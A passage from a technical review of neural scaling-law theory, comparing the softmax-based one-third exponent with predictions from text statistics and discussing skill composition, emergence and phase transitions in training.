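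$$L-L_\infty \approx \rho\int_0^\infty \ln\left(1+e^{-\sigma\Delta}\right)d\Delta = \frac{\pi^2\rho}{12\,\sigma}$$

The slope of this loss with respect to $\sigma$ is proportional to $1/\sigma^2$, so the training signal fades as the network becomes more confident. Gradient flow gives

$$\frac{d\sigma}{dT}\propto\frac{1}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \sigma\propto T^{1/3}, \qquad L-L_\infty\propto T^{-1/3}$$

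Halving the excess loss requires doubling $\sigma$, which takes eight times as many steps. (Here $T$ assumes a constant learning rate. If the rate changes, the sum of the learning rates over all steps takes its place.)

The derivation requires near ties in the data, but their frequency doesn't have to follow a power law, because any density that is finite and positive at $\Delta=0$ gives the same exponent. It also requires a sharply peaked target distribution. In experiments with a single softmax layer, the loss fell roughly exponentially when the target distribution was flat, and the exponent approached one third as the target became sharper.

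In theory, for $n$ tokens with normally distributed scores, this power law starts when $\sigma$ passes roughly $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ and stops when $\sigma$ gets close to $\sigma^*$. This range may be narrow for a language model's output. Liu and colleagues convert the entropy of text, which they take to be at most 1.69, into an equivalent $\sigma^*$ of at least 6.87. The power law would start at about 4.55, and 6.87 is only 1.5 times as large. The comparison is rough because real scores don't follow a normal distribution.

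Even so, the loss of Pythia models during training fits the prediction well. After the earliest checkpoints, the loss above a fitted constant fell with exponents close to one third, and the curves for different model sizes nearly coincided. OLMo, another family of open models, gave similar results.

The scores fit the theory less well. Their standard deviation at first grew roughly as the predicted $T^{1/3}$, but later stopped growing while the loss kept falling at the same rate. Liu and colleagues saw the same thing when they added weight decay to their small model. They think the weights were changing direction instead of growing, a case the derivation doesn't cover.

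### Attention as the bottleneck

*Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, September 2026) offers another explanation for the output scores that stopped growing. It argues that the slow learning happens in attention rather than in the output layer. Each attention head also uses softmax, to divide its attention among the earlier tokens.

Their small model has two softmax steps. The first chooses among eight internal transformations, much as attention chooses among tokens, and the second produces the output. The loss fell as $T^{-1/3}$ when at least one step had to learn a sharp distribution, and could fall much faster when neither did. When only the first step had to learn one, the output scores soon settled, but the internal scores kept growing as $T^{1/3}$.

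Liu and colleagues' near-tie argument explains why a softmax in the middle of a network has the same effect as one at the end. The share of inputs with gaps smaller than $1/\sigma$ is proportional to $1/\sigma$, and only those inputs still have a sizeable error. Any well-behaved loss is therefore proportional to $1/\sigma$, even if several layers separate the softmax from the output. The proof covers losses that are zero only when the two distributions match and whose slopes stay bounded.

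In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, many attention heads in the later layers had sharply peaked distributions, and the density of near ties was above zero. Late in training, the scores in some of these heads were still growing at close to $T^{1/3}$, but the output scores were not.

Another experiment removed the output softmax from training by having a new 160-million-parameter model match a trained model's output scores directly, using squared error. If the output softmax were the only bottleneck, both the scores and the loss should have converged much faster. The output scores did settle, but some attention scores kept growing at close to $T^{1/3}$, and the loss fell with an exponent of about one third.

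This rules out the output softmax as the only bottleneck, but it doesn't prove that attention sets the exponent, because attention scores could grow at this rate while some other slow process sets it. A more direct test would be to train language models without softmax attention and see whether the exponent changes, but all the language models in the paper use softmax attention.

### The universality hypothesis

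If width and training time have fixed exponents, depth might have one too. Each layer of a transformer adds a correction to a running representation. If all $\ell$ layers approximate much the same correction with independent errors, the errors partly cancel, and the squared error of the combined result falls as $1/\ell$. If the layers instead worked like successive steps of a smooth calculation, the loss would fall as $1/\ell^3$, and doubling the depth would divide it by eight instead of two. Liu and Gore cite evidence from an earlier paper by their group that the layers of language models mostly make similar, small updates, which favours $1/\ell$.

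In June 2026 they combined the three results into one formula:

$$L = L_\infty + \frac{c_T}{T^{1/3}} + \frac{c_h}{h} + \frac{c_\ell}{\ell}$$

They hypothesize that current transformers form a universality class, a term from physics for systems that share exponents despite differing in detail. If so, changing the data or the details of the architecture would change the constants $c_T$, $c_h$ and $c_\ell$, but not the exponents.

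The exponents for model size and compute follow from the formula. A transformer has $N \approx 12h^2\ell$ parameters, not counting the embedding table. At a fixed N, loss is lowest when $c_h/h$ is twice $c_\ell/\ell$, so width and depth should grow in proportion. N then grows as $h^3$, and the loss from limited size falls as $N^{-1/3}$. In online training with constant settings, D is proportional to T, so the exponent for data is also one third. With equal exponents, N and D should both grow as $C^{1/2}$. The excess loss then falls as $C^{-1/6}$, so halving it takes 64 times as much compute.

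If the hypothesis is right, measuring skill frequencies or spectra won't help predict a transformer's exponents. Liu and Gore also conclude that the number of training steps matters more than the amount of unique data, as long as the data is varied enough. Developers could then make further progress by reusing data, but Bordelon and colleagues saw overfitting with 5 million repeated tokens, which suggests a limit.

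### How well the fixed exponents fit

Liu and Gore compared the hypothesis with three sets of training runs. They fixed the exponents at their predicted values and fitted the constants, then estimated the exponents freely as a check.

| Runs | Data used | Predicted exponents | Free estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 13 checkpoints per model, minus the first one or two | Time 0.33 | 0.31 to 0.37, in four models |
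| Chinchilla | 235 of 245 runs | Width 1, depth 1, data 0.33 | $0.87\pm0.06$, $0.97\pm0.20$, $0.34\pm0.01$ |
| Farseer | 324 of 404 runs | Size 0.33, data 0.33 | $0.30\pm0.01$, $0.349\pm0.009$ |

The exponents for time and data agree best with the predictions. The Chinchilla width exponent is about two standard errors below 1, and the Farseer size exponent is about three standard errors below 1/3. Liu and Gore call these values broadly consistent with the theory, but the differences matter for long extrapolations. If model size N grows a thousandfold, an exponent of 0.30 leaves 26% more of the size-related loss than an exponent of 1/3.

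The way they excluded runs also favours the hypothesis. They removed the 10 Chinchilla runs with the least data and the 80 Farseer runs with the highest loss, on the grounds that the power laws apply only to well-trained models. That is reasonable in principle, but they chose how many runs to remove by minimising the standard errors of the fit with fixed exponents. Runs that fit those exponents poorly increase the standard errors, so this rule tends to remove them. They then estimated the exponents freely from the remaining runs.

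None of the three sets is well suited to separating width from depth. For Pythia, Liu and Gore fitted three constants to just six models. In Farseer, width is exactly proportional to depth, so the data contains no information about their separate effects. Chinchilla's models vary more in shape, but Liu and Gore estimate that any ratio of width to depth between about 20 and 180 results in less than 5% excess loss, which makes the effect of shape hard to measure.

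The test of the compute exponent isn't fully independent either. It takes the best model size at each level of compute from curves that already assume exponents of one third. The losses at the resulting points follow $C^{-1/6}$ closely. But the Chinchilla runs cover little more than three orders of magnitude in compute, over which $C^{-1/6}$ falls by a factor of less than four. With the loss floor as a free parameter, slightly different exponents would probably fit nearly as well. Barkeshli and colleagues get 0.16 from the same runs with a neural-network fit, and the corrected Chinchilla formula gives 0.18.

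Liu and Gore argue that research should now concentrate on the constants, but these remain imprecise even when the exponents are fixed. The best number of tokens per parameter is $(c_D/c_N)^3$, where $c_D$ and $c_N$ are the constants for data and model size, and cubing magnifies any error in their ratio. Fitted to the same 235 Chinchilla runs, their formula with separate terms for width and depth implies 36 tokens per parameter. The version with a single term for model size $N$ implies 24, partly because it uses the models' actual shapes instead of ideal ones. For Pythia, the estimate is $60\pm38$.

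The results of Barkeshli and colleagues on real text are harder to reconcile with fixed exponents. They trained two-layer models under two different rules for setting the initial weights and learning rates, and found data exponents of 0.41 and 0.51 instead of 0.33. The exponents for N were 0.50 and 0.35. Since depth was fixed, N could grow only through width. If the excess fell as $1/h$, the exponent for N would lie between 0.5, where the layers hold most of the parameters, and 1, where the embedding table does. The measured 0.35 is well below this range. The hypothesis applies to large, well-trained models, so results from such small ones can't refute it, but they show that changing the training set-up can change a measured exponent. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, which suggests that a large enough change of architecture can do so too.

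All four papers behind the hypothesis share two authors, Yizhou Liu and Jeff Gore, and reuse some of the same models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent results. The September paper does cite a separate analysis by Kühn and colleagues, who studied a single softmax with noisy gradients more rigorously but didn't test language models.

A power law in the data could also exist alongside these mechanisms. If the contributions to the loss add up, the one with the smallest exponent eventually dominates. In the skill model, the loss from rare skills falls as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$, slower than $D^{-1/3}$ whenever α is below 0.5. An exponent of one third at very large scale would therefore require either an α of at least 0.5 or a finite number of skills.

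Liu and Gore propose that the data determines the exponent early in training and softmax determines it later. A rival calculation from the statistics of text gives 0.14 to 0.19 for the early exponent. But a sum of power laws can only become flatter as training continues, so their account works only if the early power law ends.

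## Predicting a language model's exponent from its training text

The rival calculation, from *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026), combines two facts about text into a formula for the data exponent. A language model predicts the next token better when it can use more of the preceding text, but it needs more training data to learn how distant tokens affect the next one. The two numbers in the formula are properties of the text, and neither comes from a curve of loss against D.

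### From two measurements to an exponent

Let $H_n$ be the lowest average cross-entropy that any predictor can reach if it sees only the previous $n$ tokens. Extra context can only lower $H_n$, and Cagnetta and colleagues assume that it approaches the loss floor as a power law:

$$H_n - L_\infty \propto n^{-\gamma}$$

The other number describes how quickly the relation between two tokens weakens with distance. For every pair of tokens $\mu$ and $\nu$, count how often $\nu$ follows $\mu$ at a distance of $n$, and subtract the frequency one would expect if the two were independent:

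$$C_{\mu\nu}(n) = P_n(\mu,\nu) - P(\mu)\,P(\nu)$$

The largest singular value of this table, $\|C(n)\|$, gives the strength of its strongest pattern, and it falls roughly as $n^{-\beta}$. (These γ and β have nothing to do with the quantities that had the same symbols in earlier sections.)

A small dataset hides weak correlations. Suppose two tokens each make up 1% of the text, and they occur at a certain distance 5% more often than chance. In a million pairs of positions, chance alone gives about 100 co-occurrences, with a standard deviation of 10, so the 5 extra ones are invisible. In 100 million pairs, the excess is 500 and the standard deviation only 100. The noise in the measured frequencies shrinks as $D^{-1/2}$, so correlations at distance $n$ become detectable when $n^{-\beta}$ exceeds $D^{-1/2}$, up to a constant. The usable context $n^*$ therefore grows as

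$$n^*(D) \propto D^{1/(2\beta)}$$

If the model makes good use of these $n^*$ tokens and none of the earlier ones, its loss is close to $H_{n^*}$, and

$$L(D) - L_\infty \propto (n^*)^{-\gamma} \propto D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

Cagnetta and colleagues measured both numbers for TinyStories, a collection of short stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and for WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

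| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Data needed to double the usable context | 3.4 times | 3.7 times |
| Fall in excess loss when the context doubles | 20% | 17% |
| Predicted data exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Data needed to halve the excess loss | 42 times | 136 times |

Nearly all the uncertainty in the predicted exponents comes from β.

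### The random hierarchy model

The idea that detectable correlations limit the usable context comes from work on artificial languages. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) introduced the random hierarchy model for classification. *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (Cagnetta and Wyart, 2024) adapted it to predicting the last token of a sequence.

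This model generates a sentence as a tree, from the top down. It starts with one of $v$ symbols and replaces it with a group of $s$ lower-level symbols, using one of the $m$ rules for that symbol. It then replaces each of those symbols in the same way, and continues down to the tokens. The rules are random, except that no group can come from two different symbols.

Two tokens with the same parent are strongly correlated. The correlation shrinks by a factor of $m$ with each further level up to their nearest common ancestor, so each level multiplies the number of examples needed to detect it by $m^2$. The table gives the thresholds for pairs ($s=2$), 32 symbols and 8 rules per symbol.

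| Levels used | Preceding tokens used | Last tokens still possible, on average | Examples needed to detect the correlations | Distinct sequences of this length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8.7 | 341 | 256 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.1 | 22,000 | 16,000 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.7 | 1.4 million | 67 million |
| 4 | 15 | 1.4 | 89 million | $10^{15}$ |

A program that predicts by counting whole sequences needs training examples of nearly all the sequences in the last column. A deep network can learn from far fewer examples because it can infer the hidden symbols. Pairs of tokens that have the same correlations with the last token probably come from the same hidden symbol, so the network can treat those pairs as interchangeable. It can then repeat the process one level up, with hidden symbols in place of tokens.

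Shallow networks and kernel methods should do much worse. A kernel's features stay fixed during training, so it cannot learn to merge interchangeable groups. The number of distinct inputs also grows exponentially with input length. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) attributes the success of deep convolutional networks to representations that stay the same when one interchangeable group replaces another.

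Cagnetta and Wyart observed this in convolutional networks trained on a four-level version of the language. They replaced a group of tokens with another group from the same hidden symbol and measured how much the internal representation changed. Once the training set passed roughly the predicted size for that level, the swap no longer changed the representation. The loss of transformers trained on a three-level version fell in steps as the training set grew, also near the predicted sizes. However, there is no proof that gradient descent must find the hidden symbols at these sizes.

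Each step is a sudden gain, but in a tall tree the steps add up to a power law with the exponent

$$\frac{\gamma}{2\beta} = \frac{\ln\left(v^{s-1}/m\right)}{2\ln m}$$

With 32 symbols and pairs, this is one third for 8 rules and 0.22 for 11 rules, so the grammar determines the exponent.

For real text, Cagnetta and Wyart used lines from Shakespeare and Wikipedia articles, split into single characters. Correlations fell with β ≈ 1.4, so the data needed to use a context of $n$ characters should grow as $n^{2.8}$. Transformers with short context windows (the maximum number of characters they could process at once) stopped improving at dataset sizes that followed this rule. But they still had to measure the loss exponent. The 2026 theory added γ, which made it possible to predict that exponent.

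### Tests on trained models

Cagnetta and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers on slices of both datasets, and LLaMA-style transformers on TinyStories. For each slice they tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of passes over the data. To make sure data was the bottleneck, they checked that larger models would not have done better, going up to 600 million parameters for WikiText.

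They measured the exponent by fitting a straight line, on log-log axes, to the lowest loss at each dataset size among models with different context windows. The table gives 95% intervals for fits to the smallest datasets, while the predicted ranges cover one standard error.

| Dataset sizes in the fit | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.172 to 0.198 | 0.116 to 0.166 |
| Smallest 5 | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
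| Smallest 8 | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Smallest 10 | 0.163 to 0.181 | |
| Smallest 12 | 0.149 to 0.175 | |

The agreement is good for a theory that makes its predictions without using the learning curve, although the WikiText prediction is too imprecise to be a strong test. The TinyStories exponent declines as the fit includes larger datasets, and Cagnetta and colleagues claim agreement only to the first decimal place. They expect the law to fail when the usable context approaches the context window. Fitting a straight line to a curve with a loss floor would also produce such a decline.

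A more detailed test uses the loss at each position separately. Let $L_n(D)$ be the loss on tokens that have $n$ tokens before them, after training on an amount of data $D$. These curves differ widely, because predictions from a long context need more data before they start to improve. The theory implies that multiplying each loss by $n^{\gamma}$ and dividing $D$ by $n^{2\beta}$ puts all the curves on a single curve. They did collapse this way for both datasets, and the match got worse when $\beta$ was set outside its measured range.

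For the LLaMA-style models, however, the curves matched best with β between 0.6 and 0.7, well below the measured 0.88. A β of 0.65 would give a data exponent of 0.25, but these models' exponent was compatible with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

### Where the prediction could fail

The formula assumes that a model quickly learns to use any context that the data makes usable. Suppose that, once tokens at a given distance become useful, the remaining error in using them falls as $D^{-\delta}$. The total then falls as

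$$L(D)-L_\infty \propto D^{-\min(\delta,\;\gamma/(2\beta))}$$

If δ is the smaller number, the text does not determine the exponent. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated δ for GPT-2-style models on TinyStories, using contexts of up to 12 tokens and at least ten times the data needed to detect the correlations. All the estimates were above 0.185, which supports the assumption for short contexts. The assumption probably fails for shallow networks, kernels and counting methods.

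Pairwise correlations may not be a hard limit either. Cagnetta and colleagues mention an artificial hierarchical language on which convolutional networks did better than the theory allows, because these networks treat a pattern the same way wherever it occurs. An architecture with a similar advantage on real text could have a larger exponent.

Counting word pairs is enough to find β, but γ depends on longer contexts, which are too numerous to count. Cagnetta and colleagues instead estimated γ from the position-by-position losses of a model trained on the largest slice. These losses are upper bounds on $H_n$ and are tightest for short contexts. If the model has not yet learned to use long contexts well, the estimate of γ will be too small. Several kinds of transformer gave nearly the same curve, as did Mamba, a network without attention, so γ seems to be a property of the text. But the WikiText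 estimate comes from only three context lengths, those short enough for the loss to have settled.

The loss floor is a bigger problem. The theory is about excess loss, but Cagnetta and colleagues fitted γ to the total loss at each position. In an invented example where the loss falls from 4.00 with one token of context to 1.62 with 16, γ is 0.325 without a floor. Subtracting a floor of 0.8 from both losses raises γ to 0.49, and with the TinyStories β the data exponent becomes 0.28. A floor slightly above 1.0 makes it one third. But with a floor that high, the total loss would depart from a straight line on a log-log plot by about 8% in the middle of the range, and the small error on γ suggests the real measurements lie closer to a straight line than that. Omitting the floor may therefore explain only part of the gap between 0.185 and one third.

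The successful training tests can't settle this. If the loss at dataset size $D$ is close to $H_{n^*}$, the two fall together whatever the floor is. Omitting the floor then lowers both the predicted and measured exponents, so they can agree even if neither describes the loss above the floor.

Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, avoid the problem by measuring how much the loss falls when the context doubles. The floor cancels in the difference:

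$$H_n - H_{2n} \propto (1-2^{-\gamma})\,n^{-\gamma}$$

In measurements made with open models of up to 70 billion parameters, long documents had the same statistical structure at every length measured. This supports a power law in context length well beyond a few sentences. Applying the same method to TinyStories and WikiText would show how much the floor affects γ.

In *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026), the loss of Qwen and Llama models at first fell faster than a power law as the context grew, so extrapolating from the shortest contexts is risky. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) cautions that entropy estimates converge so slowly that an apparent scaling law may reflect only the limited length of the samples.

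The usable context was only a few tens of tokens even with the largest datasets in these experiments. The formula implies that a thousandfold increase in data would make it 40 to 50 times longer, or more than a thousand tokens. Nobody has tested the theory at such lengths, and WikiText already gives a reason for doubt. Its correlations follow one power law up to a distance of about 32 tokens and a different one beyond that, and Cagnetta and colleagues used only the first power law. Under their theory, the data exponent should change once the usable context passes this distance.

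### Comparison with a universal exponent of one third

The softmax theory gives a data exponent of one third for any sufficiently varied text, so the two theories predict different gains from more data. Ten times as much data cuts the excess loss by 54% if the exponent is one third, 35% if it is 0.185 and 28% if it is 0.141. The evidence for each theory comes from very different experiments.

| | Text statistics | One-third law |
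|---|---|---|
| Use of data | Repeated passes, with 8 to 64 tried | Mostly one pass |
| Proposed bottleneck | Unique text | Training steps |
| Loss floor in the main fits | None | Fitted |
| Largest models | 600 million parameters | 12 billion parameters or more |
| Data exponent | 0.14 to 0.19 | 0.33 |

Handling the floor differently could by itself explain a large gap. In their September paper, Liu and colleagues object that Cagnetta and colleagues ignore the floor. The same omission may explain Kaplan's low data exponent.

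The theories describe different limits, so they have different implications for repeating data. Cagnetta and colleagues chose the number of passes that gave the lowest loss on new text, so their models had time to learn most of what they could from each dataset. The one-third law describes training that is still unfinished. Both theories can be right about their own experiments. If slow training is the limit, more steps on the same text should help for a while, but only new text will help if the limit is correlations that can't be detected in the existing text.

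*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) reports that fitted exponents seem to depend more on the data than on details of the architecture. This favours predicting the exponent from text statistics over assuming a fixed value, though the comparison depends on how accurate the fits are. The review also lists repeated training among the open problems for the theory of scaling laws.

Liu and Gore propose that softmax takes over from text statistics later in training, which requires the early power law to end. The text-statistics theory itself allows for this, because a model can run out of context to exploit. Most TinyStories documents are no longer than 200 tokens, and extending the usable context from 30 tokens to 200 takes about 28 times as much data. After that, hardly any context is left. The early power law could also end because β changes. If correlations in a text weaken more slowly at long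 distances, the data exponent rises, so a steeper slope late in training would not by itself be evidence for the softmax explanation.

### An experiment that would separate them

A first step would be to refit the existing TinyStories and WikiText losses with the loss floor as a free parameter. The published code includes the data behind the figures, so this needs no new training. If the exponents rose to about one third for both datasets, the case that exponents depend on the text would be much weaker.

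A decisive test needs texts for which the two theories predict clearly different exponents. Artificial grammars would work well because experimenters can vary γ and β independently and calculate the loss floor instead of fitting it. The grammar rules should have unequal probabilities, since the one-third law requires near ties between the most likely tokens. Experimenters could train the same transformer on two grammars, one with γ/(2β) = 0.15 and the other with γ/(2β) = 0.5, using increasing amounts of data in a single pass at a constant learning rate.

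| If the exponent comes from | First grammar | Second grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Text statistics alone | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Softmax alone | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Both, with their losses adding up | 0.15 | 0.33 |

The last row gives the exponents at large scale, where the slower-falling part of the loss dominates. Repeating the experiment with more passes over the same text, until the loss on new text stops falling, would isolate the effect of limited data. If the second grammar's exponent then rose from 0.33 to 0.50, unfinished training had limited the single-pass result.

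## Combined skills, phase transitions and advance warning

The theories of the exponent concern the total loss, and most skill models assume that a network learns each skill regardless of the others. But many abilities that people want to forecast combine several skills. Suppose a task has five steps that must all succeed, and failures at different steps are independent. Raising the success rate of each step from 50% to 90% raises the success rate of the task from 3.1% ($0.5^5$) to 59% ($0.9^5$), about 19 times as high.

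The gain is smaller if the steps tend to fail on the same examples. If they always fail together, the task's success rate rises only from 50% to 90%. Five steps at 90% each give a task success rate of 50% if no two of them fail on the same example. So if we measure the steps separately and find that each succeeds 90% of the time, the task's success rate could be anywhere from 50% to 90%.

### Multiplying success rates

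Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, proposed this multiplication as a partial explanation of emergence. In their toy model, a network has a fixed chance $p$ of learning each component at every training step, and never forgets one. The chance that it has all $m$ components after $T$ steps is

$$\left[1-(1-p)^T\right]^m$$

The table gives times in units of $1/p$, for small $p$.

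| Components | Half-way time | Time from 10% to 90% | Rise as a share of half-way time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 317% |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 141% |
| 100 | 5.0 | 3.1 | 62% |

More components make the rise later and relatively more abrupt, but the effect is weak because the half-way time grows only as the logarithm of $m$.

The jump disappears if the components improve as slow power laws, because multiplying their success rates isn't enough to create one. Suppose each component's failure rate falls as $D^{-a}$. When there are many components, going from 10% to 90% success on the task takes $(\ln 0.1/\ln 0.9)^{1/a}$ times as much data, whatever their exact number. That is 22 times for $a=1$ and about 6,700 times for $a=0.35$.

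Okawa and colleagues tested the idea on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Each image showed a circle or triangle that was red or blue and large or small. The models trained on large red circles and variants that changed one property, and had to generate the remaining combinations. Shapes and sizes were roughly right by the fourth pass through the data, but colours stayed mostly red until about the tenth. Combinations that differed from the closest training images in one property appeared around the 20th pass. Small blue triangles, which differed in two, appeared around the 40th.

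For small blue triangles, the product of the accuracies for shape, colour and size rose suddenly, while an additive score rose smoothly. This only partly supports the multiplicative account, because colour lagged so far behind the other properties that the product mostly followed colour accuracy, and much of the jump was colour's late rise. A scoring rule can also create a jump by itself, which is a separate problem for forecasters. On photographs of faces that varied in gender, smile and hair colour, Okawa and colleagues found a similar order of learning, but one unfamiliar combination appeared before the familiar ones.

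### Skills that wait their turn

Skills can also delay one another. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network with Adam on two independent parity puzzles, one ten times as common as the other. The rarer puzzle took only about twice as long to learn, whereas it would have taken ten times as long if learning time were inversely proportional to frequency. The network made rapid progress on the rarer puzzle only after it had finished learning the common one. They call this the Domino effect.

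Their Geometry model reproduces it. Each skill $k$ has a direction $v_k$ in the space of parameters, and the network's level on that skill is how far training has moved the parameters along it:

$$s_k = (\theta-\theta_0)\cdot v_k, \qquad L = \sum_k p_k\,(1-s_k)^2$$

If the directions are perpendicular, gradient descent learns all the skills in parallel, at speeds proportional to their frequencies. Under sign descent, the most common unfinished skill has the largest slopes, so it determines the sign of nearly every parameter's total slope, and rarer skills are learned only after it is finished. The next skill then progresses just as fast. Adam's behaviour lies between these two.

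The waiting occurs only if skills share parameters, which the tokens in Kunstner and Bach's bigram model do not. Liu and colleagues showed this with a four-variable example. Sign descent reduced all four parts of the loss together when each depended on its own parameter, but one after another when the axes were rotated so that the parts shared parameters.

The Domino model simplifies this by assuming that skills are learned one at a time, in a fixed order, and that each takes the same time. Learning $n$ skills then takes a time $T$ proportional to $n$, so the excess loss of $n^{-\alpha}$ falls as $T^{-\alpha}$.

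| | Skills learned in parallel | Domino model |
|---|---|---|
| Time to learn $n$ skills | $n^{\alpha+1}$ | $n$ |
| Exponent for training time | α/(α+1) | α |
| Value for α = 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Steps needed to halve the excess loss | 8 times | 4 times |

The exponent is larger when skills are learned in turn, because the model learns a rare skill at full speed once its turn comes, instead of slowly throughout training. But the exponent for model size is α in both cases.

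A strict queue requires each skill to be far more common than the next, which power-law frequencies don't satisfy beyond the first few skills. The intermediate Resource model doesn't need this condition. If $u_k$ is the part of skill $k$ still to learn, then

$$\frac{du_k}{dT} = -\eta\,\frac{p_k u_k}{\sum_j p_j u_j + W}$$

where $W$ represents training effort lost to noise. While $W$ is negligible, the total progress across all skills is constant, and the exponent is α even if many skills improve at once. But the sum in the denominator shrinks as the network learns. Once it falls below $W$, the denominator is nearly constant, each skill again learns at a speed proportional to its frequency, and the exponent returns to α/(α+1). In the simulations, lower learning rates and larger batches reduced $W$, which would postpone this change.

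Tests on the 500-puzzle task of Michaud and colleagues fit this mixed picture. With the best-performing Adam settings, the exponents tended to lie between the two predictions. The time exponent in the original experiment, 0.45, is closer to the Domino model's 0.40 than to the 0.29 predicted for parallel learning.

The Geometry model also covers networks with more skills than parameters, whose skill directions must overlap. With 1,000 skills at frequencies proportional to $1/k$, the simulated loss fell with an exponent of about 0.34 in N, the value Hoffmann and colleagues published for Chinchilla. The match is weak evidence because it is a single number from a short list of skills, and the Chinchilla exponents are uncertain.

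Networks learn some skills late because those skills build on others. Liu and colleagues trained a network to compute the parity of bits 1 and 2, the parity of bits 3 and 4, and the parity of all four. The network began to improve on the four-bit task just after it had learned both two-bit tasks. When they replaced the four-bit task with one on four unrelated bits, the network learned the new task much later. Difficulty alone would have delayed both four-bit tasks equally, so the network must have used its earlier skills. A forecaster who knows about such a dependency can track the prerequisites, but they give little warning if the network learns the next skill immediately after them.

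### Combinations missing from the training data

A list of 10,000 skills contains more than 400 trillion sets of four, so no training corpus can include most of them. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) argues that scaling nevertheless improves performance on most combinations. Arora and Goyal assume that every passage of text requires $m$ skills, drawn at random from the list, and that multiple-choice questions can test whether a model understands the passage. They also assume that the average loss on these questions closely tracks the model's excess loss, which falls with scale as a power law.

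Suppose that a model makes mistakes on a share $\theta$ of passages. These mistakes might all involve the same few skills, but random assignment limits how concentrated they can be. At least a share $1-a$ of skills have an error rate of at most $b$ if

$$H(\theta) < m\,\theta\left[x\ln\frac{x}{a}+(1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-a}\right], \qquad x=\frac{ab}{\theta}$$

The entropy $H(\theta) = -\theta\ln\theta-(1-\theta)\ln(1-\theta)$ measures how many ways there are to choose the passages with mistakes. The right-hand side measures how unlikely it is that so many of their skills belong to the worst share $a$. With eight skills per passage and mistakes on 5% of passages, at least 80% of skills have an error rate of about 16% or less. With mistakes on 10% of passages, the limit is about 31%.

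The argument extends to pairs of skills by joining the passages two by two. Each joined passage uses $m$ random pairs of skills, and at most a fraction $2\theta$ of the joined passages contain a mistake. Halving the loss therefore gives the model the same guarantee for pairs that it previously had for single skills, and halving it again gives that guarantee for sets of four. With Hoffmann and colleagues' original exponents, each halving takes roughly ten times the parameters and ten times the data, which is a hundred times the compute.

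The guarantee covers most combinations of skills, but not any particular one. A model could satisfy it and still fail on a specific dangerous combination, or could succeed on that combination long before the theory requires. The theory also doesn't predict a jump, since the guarantee improves gradually as the loss falls, and Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence".

The theory also assumes much of the generalisation it sets out to explain, because if passages combine skills at random, low loss on new passages already implies success on unfamiliar combinations. Skills combine less randomly in real text, where legal vocabulary, for example, tends to occur with legal reasoning. Arora and Goyal allow for separate clusters of text, such as news and mathematics, but they cannot predict how fast the loss falls within each. Lower excess loss also might not mean better comprehension if a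 model improves mainly on spelling or style.

A different random-graph argument does produce a threshold. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) links two skills if a model can combine them, and relates performance on complex tasks to the largest connected group. If each skill has $c$ links on average, the share $\gamma$ of skills in that group satisfies

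$$\gamma = 1-e^{-c\gamma}$$

For a very long list of skills, the share is zero up to $c=1$, then reaches 58% at $c=1.5$ and 80% at $c=2$. Performance on a task that mixes several levels of skill is an average of several such curves, so it improves more smoothly.

### Continuous and sudden transitions

The appearance of a large connected group is a phase transition, the physics term for a qualitative change in a large system when a control quantity, here $c$, passes a threshold. An order parameter, such as $\gamma$, is a number that distinguishes the states on either side of the threshold. Some order parameters grow continuously from zero at the threshold and others jump, and this difference matters for advance warning.

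Many systems settle where some function $S(q)$ of the order parameter $q$ is lowest. Consider two such functions, both with a control quantity $r$ that gradually decreases:

$$S_1 = \tfrac{r}{2}q^2+\tfrac14 q^4, \qquad S_2=\tfrac{r}{2}q^2-q^4+\tfrac12 q^6$$

The first has its minimum at $q=0$ until $r$ falls to zero, then the minimum moves away smoothly as $\sqrt{-r}$. The second develops another minimum while the one at zero is still stable. At $r=1$ it equals $\tfrac12q^2(1-q^2)^2$, so the minima at 0 and 1 are equally deep, and below $r=1$ the lowest point jumps from 0 to near 1.

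The random variation of $q$ around a minimum is inversely proportional to the curvature there. The table gives its variance in arbitrary units.

| $r$ | $q$ for $S_1$ | Variance for $S_1$ | $q$ for $S_2$ | Variance for $S_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 10 | 1.14 | 0.1 |
| −0.1 | 0.32 | 5 | 1.17 | 0.1 |

For $S_1$, the variance grows while the order parameter is still zero, which gives advance warning of the transition, but for $S_2$ the variance is unremarkable just before the jump. Physicists call continuous transitions second-order and sudden ones first-order. Both are somewhat blurred in finite systems, such as real networks.

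### How an attention head learns to copy

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, June 2026) presents a theory in which both types occur. It studies a single attention head that must output the previous token at each position of a random sequence. In language models, such copying is the first half of an induction head, a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it.

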